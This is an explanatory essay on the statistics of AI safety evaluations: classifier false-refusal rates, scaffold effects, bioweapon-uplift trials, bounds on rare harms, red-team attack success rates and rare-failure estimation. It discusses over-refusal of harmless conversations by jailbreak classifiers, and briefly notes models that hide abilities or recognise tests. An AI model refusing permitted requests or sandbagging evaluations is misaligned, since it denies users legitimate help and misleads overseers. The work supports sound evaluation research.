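Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were effective against synthetic jailbreaks, but they also block some harmless conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that an early prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. The improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from the site. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote that this increase "was not statistically significant".

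To work out how large an increase is consistent with the data, we need the refusal rate without the classifiers. The paper's text does not give this rate, but it was probably between about 0.8% and 2.6%. The upper limit is based on the paper's chart of refusal rates, whose scale ends at 3%. The lower limit is based on the fact that the 0.38-point rise was not significant. With two separate samples of 5,000, the same rise from a lower rate would have been. A related system in the same paper had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, which fits this range.

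The answer also depends on whether Anthropic scored the same conversations with and without the classifiers. If it did, 0.38 points is a net increase of 19 refused conversations, and a paired analysis is appropriate. The paper mentions only one sample of 5,000. In a separate experiment with chemistry questions, Sharma and colleagues recorded the model's answers, ran the classifiers on those questions and answers, and counted the additional blocks. They probably did the same with the 5,000 conversations, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

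| Assumption | Rise in points (95% interval) | p-value against no difference | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, 1% refused without classifiers | 0.38 (−0.05 to 0.80) | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Separate samples, 2.5% refused without classifiers | 0.38 (−0.25 to 1.01) | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Same conversations, 19 refusals added and none removed | 0.38 (0.23 to 0.59) | below 0.00001 | 0.56 |

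In the paired analysis, the difference is statistically significant. If the classifiers made no difference, an added refusal would be as likely as a removed one, and 19 changes in the same direction would be as unlikely as 19 heads in a row. Anthropic's chart shows separate error bars for each refusal rate, which suggests that Anthropic ignored any pairing when it called the difference "not statistically significant".

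The paired result could still be non-significant if the model had answered each conversation afresh in the second condition, because its own refusals would then vary between runs. But a net rise of 19 would be non-significant only if at least 38 of the roughly 50 refusals at the 1% starting rate disappeared and at least 57 new ones appeared.

It is more useful to test whether the rise was small enough, and the pairing affects this result less. When Sharma and colleagues tuned the classifiers, they allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra wrong refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat. If we use the same margin for Claude.ai traffic, the classifiers fail the non-inferiority test under every assumption in the table, because the rise could have been slightly below or slightly above 0.5 points.

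Anthropic could have foreseen this with a power calculation. If the starting rate is 1% and the two arms use separate samples, about 4,900 conversations per arm give 80% power to show that a rise is below 0.5 percentage points, but only if the true rise is zero. If the true rise is 0.38 points, the evaluator needs about 100,000 conversations per arm with separate samples, or about 16,000 in total with pairing.

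The side effects are also larger for some users than the overall rate suggests. Sharma and colleagues tested 1,000 chemistry-related WildChat queries. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4% (95% interval about 2.4% to 4.7%). On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% on the easier MMLU set. The classifiers are meant to block information about chemical weapons, so it is unsurprising that most of the side effects fall on chemists. A company with many customers who are chemists should set a separate margin for them.

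In 2025, Sharma and colleagues presented the 0.38-point increase as evidence that the system was practical to deploy. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the 0.38% refusal rate and the extra computation had "limited the deployment viability" of the same system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also lists the increase as a drawback that frustrated users. Researchers introducing a successor have a reason to stress the older system's faults, and the complaint was partly about computation. But nobody defended the old refusal rate by arguing that it was not significantly above zero. It would mean about 3,800 extra refusals in a million harmless conversations, and Anthropic decided that this was worth reducing.

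The new system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop. To claim a clear improvement, Anthropic has to accept that the old system's increase in refusals was real, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier claim. If the samples were separate and the starting rate was 1%, the interval for that increase includes 0.05 points, so the data would not show that the new system refuses less. If the samples were paired, the interval starts at 0.23 points, which supports an improvement, though the two figures come from different models and different traffic.

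### Equivalent on average

Changes made for other reasons can have side effects on safety. Many companies run a model inside a "scaffold", which is software that calls the model several times, gives it tools or divides a task into parts. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether scaffolds make models less safe. The study gave 2,617 test cases to six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

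- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer, which the first copy may then revise.
- Map-reduce splits a question into smaller ones, has the model answer each separately, and combines the answers.

The cases came from four sets that test for social bias (BBQ), common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and refusing the right requests (XSTest with OR-Bench). After exclusions, 60,112 answers remained, each scored as safe or unsafe. Before collecting data, Gringras registered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points in either direction.

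The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when answering directly. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this rate by 0.8 points. Both falls were statistically significant (p = 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons), but also equivalent to no change within the margin, because their 90% intervals extended only to falls of 1.2 and 1.4 points. Result (a) was likewise both significant and equivalent to no change. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), so its effect was significant and well outside the margin. Part of that fall may come from how the scaffold changed the questions rather than from less safe behaviour.

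The equivalence results depend less on how the data are analysed than the significance results do. Each model answered the same cases with and without the scaffolds, and Gringras's main intervals account for this pairing. If the analysis ignores the pairing, the 95% intervals for both 0.8-point falls include zero, but the 90% intervals still lie within the 2-point margins. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.6 also makes both falls non-significant. Sorting the scaffolds into "harmful" and "harmless" by p-value would therefore give different lists after small changes in the analysis.

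The conclusion depends much more on the margin. With a margin of 1 point, which Gringras planned as a sensitivity check, neither scaffold would pass. Gringras gives two reasons for using 2 points: it is the smallest difference that "could plausibly affect a deployment decision", and it is smaller than the gap between the best and worst models on any test set. The first reason is the right kind, but Gringras doesn't support it with a calculation of harm or cost. The second is weak, because large differences between models don't make a small loss of safety acceptable.

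Gringras also acknowledges that an absolute margin allows a larger relative increase when the starting rate is low. A 2-point rise would increase the 24% rate of unsafe direct answers by about a twelfth, but it would double the rate for a model that starts at 2%.

Some individual changes are also much larger than the averages. The table shows the change in the rate of safe answers for each test set, averaged over the models. An asterisk marks results equivalent to no change within 2 points.

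| Test set | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Common falsehoods | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Refusing the right requests | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |

Only four of the twelve results pass the equivalence test. The multi-agent scaffold's small average effect combines a fall of 7.6 points on one test set with a rise of 4.1 on another. A company that cares mainly about bias would be misled by the overall figure, which also depends on how many cases each set contributes.

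The effects on individual models differ even more. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy result by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to 2.1 that extended just past the upper margin. With slightly more data, Gringras could have declared map-reduce equivalent to direct use on this test. But on the same questions, the rate of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. A finding of equivalence would have been correct for the average across models but useless to a company running either of these two.

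The two scaffolds that passed overall have the same problem. Across all four test sets, six of their twelve single-model estimates are more than 2 points from zero. For example, the multi-agent scaffold lowered GPT-5.2's rate of safe answers by 3.9 points and raised Llama 4's by 3.8. Some of this variation is chance, but Gringras tested for differences between models and found far more variation than chance would produce.

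A company should therefore apply the margin to the model it uses and the kinds of harm it cares about. This takes more data per model than Gringras had. With about 2,600 cases per condition, a 75% rate of safe answers and no pairing, the 90% interval extends 2 points either side of the estimate, so it barely fits between the margins even when the observed change is zero. The company would need about 8,000 cases per condition to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the scaffold has no effect. Pairing would reduce this number by an amount that depends on how often the scaffold changes a verdict.

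### The probability that an effect is small

Bayesian methods give the probability that a side effect is acceptable, which a TOST result does not, but they require an extra assumption. This is the "prior", a distribution describing which effects are plausible before the test. The evaluator uses the data to update the prior to a "posterior". The margins define a region of practical equivalence, and the share of the posterior inside it is the probability that the side effect is acceptable.

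The calculation for the classifiers assumes that Anthropic scored the same 5,000 conversations with and without them, and that the classifiers only added refusals. If every rate of added refusals was equally plausible beforehand, the posterior probability that the true rate is below 0.5% is about 87%. A common rule accepts equivalence only if the 95% posterior interval lies entirely inside the equivalence region, which here means below 0.5%. Here the interval extends to about 0.6%, so the result is undecided, as in the non-inferiority test.

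The 87% probability may still be more useful to a company than "undecided". If a few extra refusals would do little damage, the company could reasonably go ahead at those odds. But the method needs the same margin as TOST, and with little data the prior can largely determine the answer.

### When the hoped-for result is no effect

Studies of whether AI helps people make biological weapons measure a risk rather than an intervention, but they face the same problem as tests of side effects because the developer hopes to find no effect.

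In January 2024, OpenAI published a study in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, while others also had GPT-4. The groups with GPT-4 had slightly higher average scores for accuracy and completeness, but the differences were not statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons had made significance too hard to reach. But changing the significance threshold would not have shown how much uplift the data could rule out.

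Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger randomized trial in an actual laboratory, assigning 153 novices to work with or without help from AI models available in mid-2025. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. With groups of nearly equal size, these percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

Nine successes are too few to compare the two completion rates precisely. Their ratio is 0.8, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.8, so the AI models might have made completion much less likely or almost three times as likely. If AI help truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have only about a 28% chance of a significant result.

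Single tasks provide more information because more people completed them. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the estimated uplift is not statistically significant. It rules out a threefold uplift on a typical task, but not a twofold one. The trial is therefore reassuring if the smallest uplift of concern is fivefold, the example that Vaccaro and colleagues use.

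Because the estimate comes from a Bayesian model, we can also convert it into rough probabilities. If the posterior is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that AI help improved success at all and about a 13% chance that it at least doubled success. The chance that it changed success by less than a quarter (a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25) is only about one in three. The trial is therefore better evidence of a modest benefit than of no benefit.

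A benefit on single tasks can also compound. If a person must succeed at five tasks in a row, and AI help multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4, the chance of completing all five rises more than fivefold. The observed completion rates show no such increase, but they are too imprecise to exclude a smaller one that would still matter. A trial would need about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling in the completion rate, assuming that AI help has no effect. It would also need to use current models, because even a conclusive result for the models of mid-2025 would not cover their more capable successors.

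## Claims about harms too rare to show up in the test

A well-defended model may give so few harmful answers that an evaluation finds none. Suppose a developer tests a model with 520 hostile prompts, the number in AdvBench, and gets 5 harmful answers. After an intervention, the model gives no harmful answers to a fresh set of 520 prompts. A much weaker intervention could have given the same result, so the developer can't conclude that this one eliminated the harm.

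### What a clean run rules out

If the true harmful-answer rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For n = 520 prompts, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57%.

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For 520 prompts this gives 0.58%. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand.

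A rate of 0.57% is about 1 in 174. If an operator receives 100,000 similar prompts a year, the clean run is compatible with up to about 570 harmful answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If the grader missed half of the harmful answers, the bound would double to about 1.15%.

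The developer's claim is about a change in the rate of harmful answers, so the first run matters too. That run had five harmful answers in 520, a rate of 0.96%. A clean run would still happen about 8% of the time if the intervention only halved this rate, to 0.48%, and 0.7% of the time if it did nothing. But the starting rate is uncertain, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.2%. If the true starting rate were 0.3%, an intervention that did nothing would give a clean run 21% of the time.

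An exact test can take both runs into account. If the intervention had no effect, each of the five harmful answers would be equally likely to fall in either run, and all five would fall in the first run about 3% of the time. The developer can therefore claim some reduction, with a one-sided p-value of 0.03. To claim that the rate fell by more than half, the developer has to reject the hypothesis that it fell by exactly half. Under that hypothesis, each harmful answer would have a two-thirds chance of falling in the first run, and all five would do so 13% of the time. The result fails this second test, but would have passed if the first run had produced at least eight harmful answers and the second none.

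### Comparing two stated harm rates

The 8% figure above is the probability of a clean run if the intervention merely halved the rate, not the probability that it merely halved the rate. To judge the latter, we also need to know how probable a clean run is under a rival hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one stated hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If the intervention had removed all the harm, a clean run would have been certain, so the clean run is about 12 times as probable under "removed" as under "halved". Someone who thought both equally plausible before the test should now favour "removed" by 12 to 1, but someone who thought complete removal a hundred times less plausible than halving should still favour "halved".

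In general, the odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Kaur applies this rule to a single model that may have either an unsafe harm rate pᵤ or an acceptable rate pₛ. For a clean run of n prompts, the ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

A value of Λ₀ well below 1 is evidence that the model has the acceptable rate. With 520 prompts, an unsafe rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, Λ₀ is 0.073. The clean run is about 14 times as probable at the lower rate, and a person who began with even odds would give the unsafe rate a probability of 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77, and the same person would still give the unsafe rate a probability of 44%. A model with either of these rates would usually pass such a short test, so a pass is only weak evidence of which rate it has.

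The ratio compares only the two rates someone chose, and both may be wrong. For a reader who regards 0.5% as unsafe and 0.25% as acceptable, the same clean run gives a factor of less than 4 instead of 14.

A test that finds a harmful answer can still favour the lower rate. When the unsafe rate is twice the acceptable one, each harmful answer roughly doubles the likelihood ratio. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, one harmful answer in 520 gives a ratio of 0.15, which favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate would typically have given five. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer in 520 gives a ratio of 1.54, which favours the higher rate.

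Kaur emphasizes that at a rate of 1% the clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison can mislead, because at that rate both results favour the safer hypothesis. With 520 prompts, the two results favour opposite hypotheses and the clean run provides more evidence only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. A single harmful answer that the evaluator can reproduce also shows that the model can produce such an answer, while no number of clean prompts can show that it cannot.

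### Spreading the alternative over a range

An evaluator seldom believes that an unsafe model must have a rate of exactly 1%, so the alternative can be a range of rates, with a prior that assigns a plausibility to each. The evaluator calculates the probability of the data at every rate, then averages these probabilities, weighted by the prior. Dividing the average by the probability of the data under the other hypothesis gives a Bayes factor, which changes the odds in the same way as a simple likelihood ratio.

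Suppose the acceptable rate is still 0.5%, but all unsafe rates from 0.5% to 1.5% are equally plausible. The average unsafe rate is still 1%, yet the Bayes factor for a clean run of 520 prompts is 0.19, so the evidence for the acceptable rate falls from a factor of 14 to about 5. It falls because a model with an unsafe rate near 0.5% would pass nearly as often as an acceptable model.

If the range extends from 0.5% to 5%, the Bayes factor is 0.042, and the same clean run favours the acceptable rate by 24 to 1. A developer could therefore make its evidence of safety look stronger by extending the range to high harm rates that nobody thought plausible. The developer should justify the prior and fix it before the test, as it would a margin.

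### The rate below which a benchmark cannot help

Setting Λ₀ equal to a required threshold τ and solving for n gives the number of clean prompts needed:

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)] ≈ −ln τ / (pᵤ − pₛ)

The table shows Kaur's results when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate. A tenfold fall in the odds corresponds to τ = 0.1.

| Fall in the odds that the model is unsafe | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
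|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts to test for. AdvBench has enough prompts for a tenfold shift when the harm rate is 1%, but far too few when it is 0.1%. Comparing two versions of a model takes many more prompts because chance affects both runs. Showing that an intervention halved a 1% rate, for example, takes about 3,700 prompts per arm.

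Kaur defines a result's "evidential ceiling" as the most it can shift the odds within a fixed budget. If the developer can run at most N independent prompts, a clean run cannot reach the threshold τ when the unsafe rate is below about −ln τ / (N × (1 − r)), where r is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe one. With 100,000 prompts and r = 0.5, this boundary is about 1 in 72,000 for a twofold shift and 1 in 22,000 for a tenfold one. Kaur argues that when the unsafe rate is below this boundary, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

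The boundary depends on how many prompts a developer can afford to run. Kaur assumes a limit of 100,000, but a developer with short prompts and automatic grading might afford a million. For tests in which an AI agent works for hours, even 1,000 may be too many.

The choice of r has a limited effect on the number of prompts needed. A tenfold shift at 1% takes 458 prompts if the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate, and 255 if it is a tenth. Comparing the unsafe model with a perfectly safe one would still take 230.

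A developer can also broaden what the grader counts. If harmful answers are very rare but partly harmful ones are more common, counting both raises the rate and may bring it above the boundary. The conclusion then applies to the broader category. It is evidence about the harmful answers alone only if the rates of the two kinds rise and fall together, and a run in which the grader finds neither kind cannot show whether they do.

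### How much evidence a release needs

The threshold τ need not be a convention such as 0.1. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when

P(unsafe) × L ≤ P(acceptable) × 1

so the odds that the model is unsafe must be no higher than 1/L. If the odds before the test were O₀, the clean run has to multiply them by 1/(L × O₀) or less. That is Kaur's threshold:

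τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

For example, a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, needs τ = 0.01. At an unsafe rate of 1%, this takes 915 clean prompts. After only 520, the probability that the model is unsafe is about 7%. The expected loss is then 6.8 units for release and 0.93 for delay, so the regulator should wait.

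But if the regulator had started with a 10% probability that the model was unsafe, τ would be 0.09 and 478 clean prompts would have been enough. With a starting probability of 1%, two would have been enough. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but a developer who is already confident that the model is safe can meet the threshold with almost no testing. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the starting probability, or the evaluation should report the result for several starting probabilities so that readers can see where the decision changes.

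### When a failed attack counts as evidence

Many evaluators hire skilled people or run software to attack the model, changing tactics as they learn, instead of using a fixed list of prompts. The same arithmetic applies if we replace the two harm rates with q₁, the probability that the whole attack succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀, the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed attack then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

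| Success against unsafe models | Success against acceptable models | Odds fall after one failure | Odds fall after five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9-fold | 59,000-fold |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 90% | 90% | not at all | not at all |

Kaur's success rates are hypothetical. All three attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe models, so they would have the same reported attack success rate, but their failures provide very different amounts of evidence that a model is safe. If graders counted any explanation of school chemistry as a dangerous answer, the attack would succeed against nearly every model, and a failure would more likely reflect a poor attempt by the attacker than a safe model. One failure of the attack in the first row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

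To estimate q₁, an evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. If the attackers cannot get dangerous answers out of that model either, their failure against the real target means little. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their attacks on these models succeed. The evaluator also needs an estimate of q₀, which is harder to get because it requires models already established to be acceptable. An upper bound on q₀ is enough for a cautious calculation.

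A small control gives an imprecise estimate of q₁. If an attack succeeds in 9 of 10 independent attempts on reference models, the exact 95% interval for q₁ runs from 55% to nearly 100%. With q₀ at 10%, one failure against the target would divide the odds by nine if q₁ is 90%, the best estimate, but only by two if q₁ is 55%. The control must also resemble the target, and it will overstate the attack's power if the target hides its abilities when tested.

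Anthropic's first trial of its classifiers, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, had no formal control of this kind. The later public trial partly makes up for this, because outside attackers broke a less strict version with similar effort. Their success makes the earlier failure to find a universal jailbreak more informative, although the participants, the questions and the feedback participants received differed between the two trials.

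Evaluators must also count trials correctly. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the answer to the one before, has completed one trial. A second independent trial has to start again with another person or random seed and use nothing from the first. Kaur considers miscounting trials the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favour.

All of Kaur's results assume that trials are independent. When prompts are similar, a run with no harms is more likely at any given harm rate, so it is weaker evidence that the rate is low. Kaur also concedes that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumed, not measured on current models.

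The prompts must also represent the requests the claim covers. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to check them against. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski's *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* studies the general problem of when tests on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks.

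### Testing for the absence of a capability

A developer can support the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability without using starting odds, by testing whether the model succeeds at the dangerous task less often than a ceiling, p₀. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treats the claim as a one-sided test of this kind. "Absent" then means "less frequent than p₀", which is weaker than the everyday sense of the word.

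If p₀ is 1%, the developer can reject the null at the 5% level after 299 trials with no successes. With more trials, the developer can still reject it after an occasional success.

| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 39% |

The shortest test is therefore a poor choice even for a model well below the ceiling, because a model with one chance success in 299 trials fails the test. A developer with only 100 trials cannot pass at all, since rates up to 3% remain possible even with no successes.

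According to their abstract, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied such calculations to published data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the policy claims attached to them. Such a report may describe its own trials accurately, but a model's failure in every trial does not show that its success rate is below the threshold if there were too few trials to rule out a rate that high.

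They also give corrections for testing many capabilities at once. The simplest, Bonferroni's, lowers the error rate for each of ten tests to 0.5%, which raises the number of trials needed in a clean run from 299 to 528. A developer needs the correction only if it will claim the absence of each capability separately, not if it will make a joint claim that all ten are absent.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

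Sequential tests let an evaluator check the results after every prompt without the increased chance of a false claim that comes from repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value. Abraham Wald devised the oldest, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. As *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) explains, the evaluator chooses two rates with an "indifference region" between them, where either verdict would be acceptable. After each trial, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio and stops testing when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit.

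Suppose the unsafe rate is 1%, the acceptable rate is 0.1%, and the limits on the likelihood ratio are 20 and 1/20. The ratio starts at 1. Each harmless answer multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each harmful answer multiplies it by 10. If every answer is harmless, the ratio falls below 1/20 after 332 prompts and the evaluator accepts the model. One harmful answer does not end the test, but the model then needs about 254 more harmless answers to be accepted. Two harmful answers near the start bring the ratio to almost 100, and the evaluator rejects the model at once.

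If the true rate is 0.1%, this test uses a little over 400 prompts on average, about a third fewer than the 628 that a fixed test of similar reliability needs. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes sequential tests for AI agents. In its example, an agent should complete 90% of its tasks, and the test must detect a drop to 80%. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109, and *AgentAssay* reports that the sequential test averages 52 if the agent still completes 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%. The figure of 34 is too low. Wald's formula gives an average of about 54 in both cases, which is still about half the fixed number, and no test with the stated error rates can average fewer.

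More recent work extends the idea to evaluations with no planned end. An e-value is a number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) likens it to the money held by someone who starts with one dollar and bets against the null in a fair game. The bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so an evaluator who stops when the e-value reaches 20 wrongly rejects the null at most 5% of the time. Grünwald, De Heide and Koolen give the general rule, which sets the threshold at one divided by the permitted error rate.

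In the example above, the e-value against "the rate is 1% or more" is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, and it reaches 20 after 332 harmless answers. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds on this kind of ratio for audits in which the evaluator also chooses later questions based on earlier answers. Both methods still need more answers when the harm is rarer. With rates of 0.01% and 0.001%, the same sequential test needs about 33,000 harmless answers.

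### Making rare failures common enough to count

Evaluators can estimate the rate of a rare failure through importance sampling, which draws answers from a less safe model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference. Suppose the model being tested gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, and a less safe version gives it once in 10. The evaluator counts each harmful answer from the less safe version as 1/10,000 of a harmful answer, because the tested model is 10,000 times less likely to produce it. A thousand samples from the less safe version yield about 100 harmful answers, which give an estimated rate of 1 in 100,000 with an error of about 10%. Sampling the tested model directly would take about 10 million attempts for the same precision.

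This example is ideal because every harmful answer has the same weight. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the method to language models and identifies the main difficulty as building an unsafe model that produces the same harmful behaviour as the target. If the target also fails in a way that the unsafe model rarely does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error will not be detectable from the samples.

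*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses the developer's original question, whether an intervention made failures rarer. If a model gives about 2,000 answers before further training and another 2,000 after it, typically none are failures. Both failure rates are then below about 0.15%, but nobody can tell which is lower. The method reverses the change that training made to the model's scores for possible next words until failures become common enough to count. It then estimates the rates at normal settings from measurements taken before the failure rate starts to level off. The paper warns that simply extending a fitted line to those settings would be reckless.

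Another approach divides one rare event into several less rare ones. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can be the last of five steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has occurred. *SCARCE* (2026) uses this idea with a learned measure of how close an answer is to failure. With 2,000 samples per step, it would need about 10,000 samples instead of 10 million.

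Kaur says that a result of this kind, an adaptive method whose cost grows more slowly than one divided by the harm rate, would move the boundary. The calculation for clean benchmark runs would still hold, but "no affordable benchmark can certify this" would no longer mean that no affordable test can. How far the boundary moves depends on whether the measure of closeness leads towards the failures that matter. A model might give a catastrophic answer to one unusual request without giving mildly bad answers to similar ones.

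Searching for a model's worst failures helps repair it but does not estimate how often those failures will happen. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that OpenAI's simulations of ordinary deployment lose precision when events are rare enough. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour an assessment finds is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

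## Measured drops that have another explanation

A test can reject the hypothesis that the drop is 3 points or less without showing what caused it. The measured number of harmful answers may fall because the model behaves better, because the grader misses them, or because the model has stopped answering. In Mayo's terms, "the model is safer" has passed a severe test only if the evaluation would probably have shown a smaller drop had either of the other two explanations been true instead.

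Before collecting data, the evaluator should list the alternative explanations for a drop and plan an observation that could distinguish each one from a real improvement. Some of these observations can't be made later. For example, the evaluator can't relabel answers that weren't saved.

| Rival explanation | What the evaluator would see if it were true |
|---|---|
| The scorer changed its verdicts | The drop shrinks when experts label answers from both arms without knowing which arm they came from |
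| The model became less capable or refuses more | Correct answers to harmless questions fall too |
| The test items resemble the training data | The drop shrinks on new items from another source |
| The model recognizes the test | The drop shrinks when the test looks like ordinary use |

### Scores that depend on the format

In the scaffolding study, Gringras also gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. A program read off the chosen option in the multiple-choice version, and an AI judge scored the open-ended answers. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers, with gaps calculated before rounding.

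| Test set | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

A developer that tested its old model with multiple-choice questions and its new one with open-ended questions could therefore report almost 20 points less sycophancy even if the two models were identical. The format also affects which model looks best, since GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of the five on multiple-choice questions and Claude Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic on open-ended ones. The two formats had different scorers, so the gaps reflect both the format and the scorer.

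Format probably also explains part of the 7.3-point fall in measured safety under the map-reduce scaffold, which usually lost the answer options when it split up a question. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered none. Putting the options back also changed the prompts in other ways, so we can't tell from this experiment exactly how much of the fall came from the missing options.

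The scoring rule can also change the result. An earlier version of the study used keywords to decide whether a model had refused a request. Over 11,622 answers, this method's agreement with the AI judge had a kappa of only 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Gringras reports that the keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings, because it tends to score long-winded reasoning as partial compliance. An intervention that only makes a model wordier could therefore change its refusal score. A separate programming error produced a false 48-point gap on a test of factual knowledge, and Gringras found it by reading the raw answers next to their scores.

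How to count unreadable answers is another scoring decision. With the ReAct scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro's score on the multiple-choice sets fell by 1.6 points if Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe and rose by 0.6 points if Gringras left them out.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and measurement validity means that each reported rate measures its quantity accurately.

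Their main example of incoherence is a published study that reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack method and 31% for an older one, on the same model. The study in effect counted a request as successful for the new method if any of 392 answers was harmful, but generated only one answer per request for the old method. Even if only one answer in 100 is harmful, a set of 392 will include a harmful one 98% of the time, so these figures can't show which method is better.

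A useless filter can look excellent if the evaluator allows fewer attempts per request with it than without it. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, with or without the filter. An evaluator who allows 20 independent attempts per request without the filter but only one with it will report that the share of requests that succeed fell from 88% to 10%.

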